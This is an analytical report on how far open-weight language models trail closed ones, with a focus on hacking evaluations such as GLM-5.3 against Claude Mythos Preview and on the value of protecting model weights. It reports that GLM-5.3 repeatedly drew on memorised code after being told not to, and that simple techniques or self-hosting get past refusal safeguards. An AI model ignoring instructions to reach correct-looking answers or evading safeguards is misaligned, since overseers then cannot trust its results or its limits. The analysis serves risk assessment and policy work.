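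Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover several years, because developers improve on each one until it no longer separates good models from better ones. They divided the history of language models into three eras, chose tests that suited each, and timed how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

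Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with every era, but three eras are very few for a trend, and six months is not half of 8.5. The measured time also depends heavily on the choice of tests, as their figure for o1-preview shows. Raschka's 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 go back to the day o1-preview came out, so on the Progress Index the original R1 had caught up in a little over four months. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, DeepSeek took twice as long and needed an updated version of R1.

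Extrapolating such trends has already failed once. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. On that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the company's Progress Index. Dborin had not taken the extrapolation very seriously, because the same analysis on 18 separate benchmarks showed an average lag that stayed almost flat at just under five months. The main index had apparently made open models seem to be catching up faster than they were on most individual tests.

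### The British study of hacking ability

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) directly measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April. AISI chose them because each may have been the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

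The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each of which tests a specific skill such as finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography, or working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI grouped the tasks by the experience that a person would need:

| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
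| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven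 months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when new.

AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months for the best open-weight model, since V4-Pro was further behind on the network. In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. The lag seems to have narrowed, but the two ranges overlap, and AISI has not published the earlier tests in the same detail.

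The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help with attacks that V4-Pro sometimes completes, but not with those where it always gets stuck. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so actual costs may differ.

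Safeguards hardly got in the way. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI simply asked again.

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer networks than tasks. A model that stalls at step 11 may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may be bad at sustaining a long plan, and the step count does not show which. The simulated networks also have no defenders responding to attacks, so the step counts overstate what any of these models could do against a well-guarded company. This matters less for estimating the lag, because the closed models had the same advantage.

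The timing of the study is a bigger limitation. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

### The American assessments

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published the same month, found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which again gives a lag of about four months. The agreement is useful because CAISI used different tasks. Its main test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. It scores how powerful an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) the model can build from each. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

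To place models on a common scale, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks up when American models first reached the open-weight model's ability. On its charts, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model has an even chance on a task, a model 400 points stronger should succeed about 91% of the time. The method can compare models that were not all tested on the same tasks, but it gives each model a single ability score per chart, which can hide a weakness in one crucial step.

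CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Cloutier and colleagues had reached the same result with their own tests. So by CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

Kimi K3 showed the opposite pattern. Cloutier and colleagues scored it above Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks. But when CAISI and AISI ran it on the 32-step network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. The institutes did not estimate how many months behind this put K3. They had less evidence than for GLM-5.2, because K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone.

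K3 completed the whole network in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate, but if K3's chance is one in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker with ten tries has a 65% chance of at least one success. Against a real company, the failed attempts might alert the defenders. A lag based on average steps therefore suits attacks where a failure gives the attacker away, but for unmonitored targets, the first full success may be the better milestone.

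Epoch's index for hacking, which combines about fifteen benchmarks and mostly measures how well models build exploits, produced a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October 2026 where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Score on Epoch's hacking index |
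|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | by August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 165 |

By then the best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests, and that gaps of two or three points between neighbouring models may mean little. The lag of six to seven months was measured in October. GLM-5.3 had been in use since at least August, so its lag at release was shorter. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos Preview on one skill, building complete exploits.

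By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 is no further behind in hacking than in general ability, so the larger hacking lag in Epoch's two indices doesn't hold for every open-weight model. Developers can choose how much to train for hacking, and Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that further training mattered more than a model's architecture. GLM-5.1, which has the same base as GLM-5, matched Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs. The lag in hacking can therefore shrink quickly when one developer decides to work on it.

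### Public and private tests

When a benchmark's questions and answers are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train models on similar tasks until the score no longer reflects ability on anything else. In the spring of 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Both lags had been growing since the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, which contradicts the halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe.

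Artificial Analysis saw a similar effect in October 2026, when it rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it came from tests with secret questions or answers. The best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The new index also contained different subjects and harder tasks, so secrecy may not explain the whole change. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first overall on one of the nine tests, which involves working in a computer terminal. But on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, it scored 37% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60%, although Raschka found the two level on the Progress Index.

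Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8, and it found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored about 91%. This near-tie is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable, because Mythos Preview scored only two points higher. When every strong model scores near the top of a test, the first closed model to match an open model's score may be quite old or very recent, more or less by chance.

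A model whose score is inflated by practice on public questions should do worse on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and its score should fall further than its rivals' scores. Comparing an easy public test with a hard private one cannot show whether a score is inflated in this way. Artificial Analysis provides a better check for its test of factual knowledge, because it published a subset of questions calibrated to match the secret set. A developer that had trained on the published questions would score noticeably higher on them than on the secret ones.

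Private tests can also make open-weight models look worse than they are. To keep their questions secret, testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the score without anyone noticing. CAISI guarded against this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checking its results against those Z.ai had published for two public benchmarks. The results agreed, so the PortBench gap is probably real.

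### Which dates to count from

The usual calculation measures the lag from a closed model's release, although its developer has had the model for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Claude Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable 5. If they are right, measuring from the end of training increases Ergo's lag behind Fable 5 from 175 days to 289. The extra time matters for a security floor because a thief could have taken the weights at any point during it.

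Raschka and Epoch AI both acknowledge that private models may have been ahead of the public ones, in which case comparing public models would understate the lag. This error shows up late, when a company releases a model far above the previous trend or reveals when it finished training. On its hacking index, Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. A lag measured the day before such a model appears would miss an advantage that its developer already held. For models that a company never releases, like those discussed in the previous section, outsiders have no date from which to measure the lag.

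The open-weight side of the calculation has a similar problem, because some developers offer an open-weight model as a service before they publish its weights. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. When Artificial Analysis published its new index on 27 October, it listed Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, with 46 points, but Moonshot did not release those weights until eight days later. The best models that anyone could download that day scored 32, less than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. The leading closed model scored 58, so open-weight models were 12 points behind if K3.1 Pro counted and 26 points behind if it did not.

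For criminals who want to escape monitoring, the lag should be measured to the date the weights were released. The Chinese government could ask a domestic developer for a model before the public gets it, so for that government even the date the service launched may be too late. Researchers can also check the lag by running the downloaded weights themselves. If the weights score lower than the service did, the lag based on the service's scores was too short.

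### How much effort the testers put in

A model's score depends on how long it is allowed to work, what tools it has and how well the tester sets it up. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. The best open-weight models then available, run at their highest setting, scored three points below Opus 5.5's lowest result. Comparing models at different effort settings could therefore make a 26-point gap look like a three-point gap.

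The measured lag also depends on how testers set up the model. CAISI used instructions that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without them. The leading models all scored above 94% on those tests, so a drop of that size could change the apparent lag by months. Iozzo found that open-weight models were behind Opus on harder bug-hunting targets, but that a good harness, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, closed most of the gap.

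AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up for them, which a determined attacker would do. But the same attacker could tune a stolen closed model, and tuning shortens the lag only if it helps the open-weight model more. Giving both models better tools and larger budgets would show whether the gap changes. AISI tried part of this by raising the limit to 50 million tokens per task and using its full set of 96 tasks. The open-weight models still matched the same closed ones, so it is unlikely that a tight token limit had produced the result.

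Computing power also limits attackers, because the largest open-weight models need expensive servers. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A hobbyist may therefore have to wait longer for the same capabilities than a criminal group that can rent servers.

### The estimates side by side

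The best measure of the lag for judging a security floor would cover a specific dangerous ability, use private tests, allow for an attacker's full effort, and run from the day a thief could first have taken the closed model to the day anyone could download an equally capable one. No published estimate meets all four conditions. AISI's study comes closest for hacking, and accounting for most of what it omits, except the tuning of open-weight models, would lengthen its estimate. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable working figure for released models, but planning on the longer end would be unsafe for an ability that an open-weight developer has decided to pursue.

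| Measure | Open-weight model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index (Raschka) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Progress Index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Progress Index (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |
| General index (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
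| Agent benchmarks (Cloutier and colleagues) | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agent benchmarks (Cloutier and colleagues) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
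| Hacking, internal tests (AISI) | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, 70 narrow tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 5 months |
| Hacking, 70 narrow tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, 32-step network (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking (CAISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| Hacking index (Barry) | GLM-5.3, as of October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

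## Checking the lag on a dangerous capability: Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Open-weight models can reach a single ability much sooner or much later than the average lag suggests, so anyone judging a security floor should also check the lag for the ability that made protection seem necessary. In 2026 that ability was building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could do this, on 7 April. On 28 August, 143 days later, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at it.

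### The restriction in April

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could start repairing software before attackers had anything similar. Fasano and colleagues, writing for the company, explain that it did this because the pace of AI progress had led it to expect other models with the same ability. Anthropic expected the restriction only to buy time, so the arrival of a downloadable rival doesn't show that the restriction failed.

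For more than three months, open-weight models seemed far from catching up. In the joint American and British tests in July, Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, did not complete any exploits. K3 still scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to NIST, the American standards institute that CAISI belongs to, because the test gives credit for each milestone towards an exploit.

In late July, someone who looked only at finished exploits would have seen no sign of an open-weight model that could build them. GLM-5.3 arrived a few weeks later. The milestone scores were a better warning, because they had already risen from 21% for GLM-5.2 in June to 32% for K3. For a dangerous capability, partial progress may be worth tracking more closely than full success, because the success rate can stay at zero until shortly before an open-weight model catches up.

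### Z.ai's two-week delay

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019. In January 2026, Z.ai became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange, according to CAISI. The company launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, warning that the model was very capable of finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

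SemiAnalysis noted that Z.ai first made the model available through its own services. According to Baptista and Chen's news report on the launch, Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users in a "trusted access" programme. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai had also built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks.

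Of these protections, only the trained refusals came with the weights released on 28 August. NIST (2026) had pointed out in its July assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its refusals too.

The delay could still do some good, because it gave security partners time to try the model and gave Z.ai a chance to change its plans if the tests went badly. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limit with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

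Two weeks is very little time to find flaws, repair them and get the repairs to users, but without the delay the lag would have been 129 days instead of 143. The lag therefore depends on when open-weight developers decide to publish as well as on how fast they can train a model. Z.ai's decision to delay also suggests that at least one open-weight developer accepts that some abilities call for caution before release.

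### How close the two models were

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, found it to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, Fasano and colleagues report. On 29 September, Anthropic published a direct comparison of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, and chance alone could move it by about 4.6 points in either direction. That margin assumes the attempts were independent, but attempts on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so the real margin is wider. GLM-5.3 could therefore be as good as Mythos Preview, somewhat worse or slightly better.

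The totals also don't show how many different flaws each model could exploit, and two models with nearly equal totals could differ greatly in this. The number 410 is ten times the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, which suggests ten attempts at each. If so, GLM-5.3's 50 successes could mean that it exploited the same five flaws every time, or that it exploited all 41 at least once. A model limited to five flaws would be less useful to an attacker, because fixing those five would stop it.

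The two models are also close on overall ExploitBench scores, which include partial progress. Baptista and Chen give Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. The other figures come from the American government's tests.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tested or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | NIST |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | CAISI |
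| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai |

Z.ai and CAISI may have set up the test differently, so a gap of less than three points between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview means little. GLM-5.3's rise from 21% to 54.4% is too large to dismiss for that reason. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable of developing exploits as the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

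This outside support is important because both companies had an interest in the comparison. Z.ai gains customers by matching a famous American model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, had accused it of distillation, and uses GLM-5.3 as evidence that dangerous abilities are spreading without adequate controls. Anthropic also reported that simple techniques usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude's. On the exploit test, though, Anthropic conceded that a competitor had nearly matched its restricted model, which it had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

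GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview but, by Z.ai's own figures, was far behind Mythos 5, the best closed model of August. Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to vetted organisations. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. After six hours the totals were 130 and 247. Mythos 5 gained 66 tasks from the extra four hours and GLM-5.3 only 25, so extra time would have helped an attacker more with the closed model.

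GLM-5.3 looked stronger at finding flaws, which is a different skill from exploiting them. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark built around real software flaws. If Fable 5's safeguards were active during that test, its score would understate what the model could do for someone who stole its weights.

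### Why Epoch's index gives a longer lag

Barry found a lag of six to seven months on Epoch's hacking index, which seems like a much wider gap than a near-tie with Mythos Preview. Most of the difference comes from the dates, because the index lag is counted up to October, when GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for over a month.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, were the first closed models on Mantell and Stewart's list to match GLM-5.3's index score. The lag from then to 28 August is just under five months, almost the same as the 143 days between Mythos Preview's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

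The dates don't fully explain why Mythos Preview was five points ahead of GLM-5.3 on the index but nearly level with it in Anthropic's exploit test. On a composite index, poor results on some benchmarks lower a model's score even if it does very well on one kind of task. SC Media noted that GLM-5.3 did less well than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks. A composite index is the better guide to how useful a model is for hacking in general, but the exploit test is more relevant to whether the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview has spread.

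### Whole attacks take longer to match

GLM-5.3 was further behind on full intrusions, which take many interdependent steps, than on exploits, which get an attacker through one barrier. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of the tasks and completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's strongest result for any open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

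Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 is the right comparison, open-weight models took about eight months to reach this point, compared with less than five months for exploits. This estimate is rough because "at least once" is a low bar, and two models can clear it with very different reliability. But AISI had found a similar split for GLM-5.2 between narrow tasks and a whole simulated network.

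Irregular also found a reason for caution about scores for finding flaws. In a separate test, its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to identify them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model drew on code it remembered from training, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes to confirm what it had already found. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has been changed, but that skill is less useful against private software it has never seen.

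Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so the problem doesn't necessarily favour GLM-5.3 in a comparison. However, Mythos Preview was several months older than GLM-5.3, and the problem could favour any newer model over an older one, since the newer model may have trained on public discussion of flaws that were new to the older one.

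### Who can run GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to SemiAnalysis, so people already running GLM-5.2 only had to download GLM-5.3 to get the new abilities.

Z.ai also published a variant called GLM-5.3 Flash, which is too large to run on a home computer. Its 320 billion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, fill about 320 gigabytes of memory, roughly ten times what a top home graphics card holds. A rented server with several data-centre chips can hold them. The cost is not much of an obstacle for organised criminals. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experimental attack on the Firefox browser that needed only about $1,000 of computing.

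### Lambert's claim that an open Mythos would have been "fine"

If a dangerous ability became downloadable on 28 August, the following months should give some indication of how dangerous it was. About a month after the release, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people fear Mythos, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview with open weights in April, there would have been more security incidents, but the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected existing trouble to accelerate, with no sudden jump in risk.

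The argument was a reply to strong warnings. On 10 April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats such warnings as a prediction that the facts can refute.

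There is good reason to expect less damage than the warnings suggested, because a working exploit is only one part of an attack. Lambert points out that in the Firefox experiment, an attacker would still have to set up a website and get victims to visit it. Criminals also need more than a better exploit to find worthwhile targets, avoid notice and turn access into money.

But the calm that Lambert observed in September is weak evidence about what would have happened if a copy of Mythos Preview had been on the open internet in April. In the months between, defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and repairs had begun by the time GLM-5.3 was released. If those repairs prevented harm, the calm was partly a result of keeping Mythos Preview closed. Events after August are therefore a better test of Anthropic's warning, which was about these abilities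 spreading later, than of Wiblin's, which was about April.

A month is also a short trial, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not discover a break-in for months. Even then, people may not know that GLM-5.3 was involved, since a criminal who runs it privately leaves no record with a developer. Public evidence will therefore tend to undercount the misuse of open-weight models relative to closed ones.

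By 30 October a wave of serious flaws had become public, and people were calling the month "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the earlier claim but admitted to being "nervous about it". Lambert doubted whether "fine" was the right word for the costly changes the software industry would have to make, though it still seemed to suit readers who had expected difficulty all along. Lambert also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe, such as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had warned in April of "chaos". Lambert wrote that the chaos had so far been limited to those who run large digital products. Lambert's revised position is that open-weight models of this kind bring an expensive and turbulent period that people can manage, as long as public infrastructure keeps working.

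### Whether open models caused the autumn's flaws and attacks

Black October's disclosures included critical flaws in GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, and PHP2Shell, which affected PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. If open-weight models had found these flaws, that autumn's events would be strong evidence about what happens when people can download models with dangerous abilities.

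Lambert mentions both, along with a suspected theft of cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, without tying any of them to a particular model. The Binance case would be poor evidence anyway, since cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before AI could hack. A count of disclosures is also weak evidence, because it rises when defenders find and report more flaws, as they should, and doesn't measure how many flaws criminals have used. Lambert cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain, and reads it as a sign that the system was working.

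Some discoveries did come from an open-weight model, but the model's own developer made them. Z.ai said it had used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. According to SC Media, some of the flaws were about 40 years old. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws with GLM-5.3. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggested that the model could help companies that want a cheaper way to check their systems. GLM-5.3 may have been the first model of this class that small companies outside Project Glasswing could use without asking permission.

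Those old flaws had survived decades of human inspection, and from 28 August anyone with a suitable server could look for more of them. An open-weight model can also help attackers exploit a flaw that a closed model found. A defender might find a flaw with a closed model and publish a repair, and an attacker could then use an open-weight model to work out from the repair how to exploit machines that don't have it yet. Ament and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3 could do the attacker's step with Firefox.

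The public evidence from the autumn does not settle whether open-weight models are harmful. It does count against the most alarming forecasts of what would happen once such a model was available to everyone, at least over the first two months.

### What theft in April would have changed

If a spy agency had secretly copied the Mythos Preview weights on the day of the announcement, it would have had an unmonitored tool for building exploits, and no downloadable model would have matched it for the next 143 days. If Cloutier and colleagues are right that training ended in mid-February, a thief could have taken the weights even earlier, more than six months before GLM-5.3 became public.

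The agency would have searched for flaws at the same time as the defenders in Project Glasswing, and often in the same software. It could have used any flaw it found until a defender found it too and users installed the patch. It would still have needed computing power, and people to turn exploits into successful operations, but intelligence agencies have both. A criminal group could have done the same on a smaller scale.

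After 28 August, the stolen copy would have lost most of its value for building exploits, because GLM-5.3 was free and nearly as good. It would probably have kept some value for other hacking tasks, given its five-point lead on Epoch's index. The agency would also have kept whatever it had gained in the meantime, such as documents copied in June. It could also have kept its access to networks it had already entered, even after the original flaws were fixed. The benefit of a few months' exclusive use can therefore last much longer than the lag.

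If a thief had posted the weights online, everyone would have had the model in April, including defenders whom Anthropic had not invited, but attackers would have had it before any of the repairs. This is close to the case Lambert had in mind. If Lambert is right, the autumn's turbulence would have come several months earlier, with less preparation. Quiet theft is arguably worse for its victims than a leak, because defenders neither receive the model nor learn that they need to hurry. The public calm after GLM-5.3's release provides almost no evidence about quiet theft, since everyone knew that GLM-5.3 was available.

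## Working out what the time gained is worth

The value of a security floor depends on how much time it gains and on what attackers and defenders would do with that time. Even a few months can be valuable if attackers could do serious damage in them, or if defenders use them to prepare. A short lag is therefore not enough to support the sceptics' conclusion that a floor is worth little.

### Delay as time to prepare

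The AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees with the sceptics, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), that nobody can permanently stop a dangerous capability from spreading. Although the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Hacking a power grid requires only a fixed level of ability, so a permanent ban on access would have to become more intrusive every year and would still fail.

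Toner proposes treating the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For hacking, that could mean teaching critical infrastructure operators what to expect, or building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software. Delaying open equivalents or predicting a capability earlier lengthens the buffer. It can be longer than the lag, because preparation can start before any model has the ability. AISI uses the narrower idea of "preparation time", the months in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without safeguards.

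Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why such a period exists and why it keeps coming back. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets for an investment of *i* dollars as

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where *f*ₕ converts money into computing operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so both functions rise over time. As a result, the investment needed for a given performance falls, and more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price halved about every six months. The same progress gives the biggest spenders more performance for their money, so they tend to reach the next dangerous ability first while others are still catching up with the last one.

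Pilz and colleagues argue that society's defences depend on how long a harmful capability takes to reach malicious users after a leading developer discovers it. Theft shortens that time, because a thief gets the model without investing in its development.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends preparation, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from a given spread of a capability. A Lawfare commentary goes further. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. That is a good argument against trying to deny access for ever, but a poor one against delaying access, because securing those systems takes time.

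### A formula for the value of protection

For a single model, the value of better protection is roughly

$$V = \Delta p \times h \times m$$

Here Δ*p* is the fall in the chance that somebody steals the weights, *h* is the extra harm per month that a thief could do with the stolen model beyond what the best open-weight model already allows, and *m* is the number of months until an open-weight model matches the stolen one.

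Suppose, using invented numbers, that better security lowers the chance of theft from 15% to 5% and that a thief would do $1 billion of extra harm a month.

| Months until an open equal | Calculation | Value of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 × $1 billion × 2 | $0.2 billion |
| 5 | 0.10 × $1 billion × 5 | $0.5 billion |
| 9 (4 months of internal use, then 5 after release) | 0.10 × $1 billion × 9 | $0.9 billion |

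A thief can steal a model's weights before release, so a developer that uses a model privately for four months has almost twice as much lead time to protect as the public lag suggests.

Cutting the lag from five months to two reduces the value of protection by 60%, to $0.2 billion for each new model. A developer that released three such models a year would therefore gain $0.6 billion a year from protection with a two-month lag. With a five-month lag it would gain slightly less than $1.5 billion, because the periods would overlap and a thief who already had one stolen model would gain less from a second.

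The value would not return if newer models stopped being more dangerous than older ones. Pilz and colleagues describe a performance ceiling in handwritten digit recognition, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and later progress hardly mattered. If some kind of attack has a similar ceiling, open-weight models will eventually reach it, and guarding the weights of closed models will no longer help prevent that attack.

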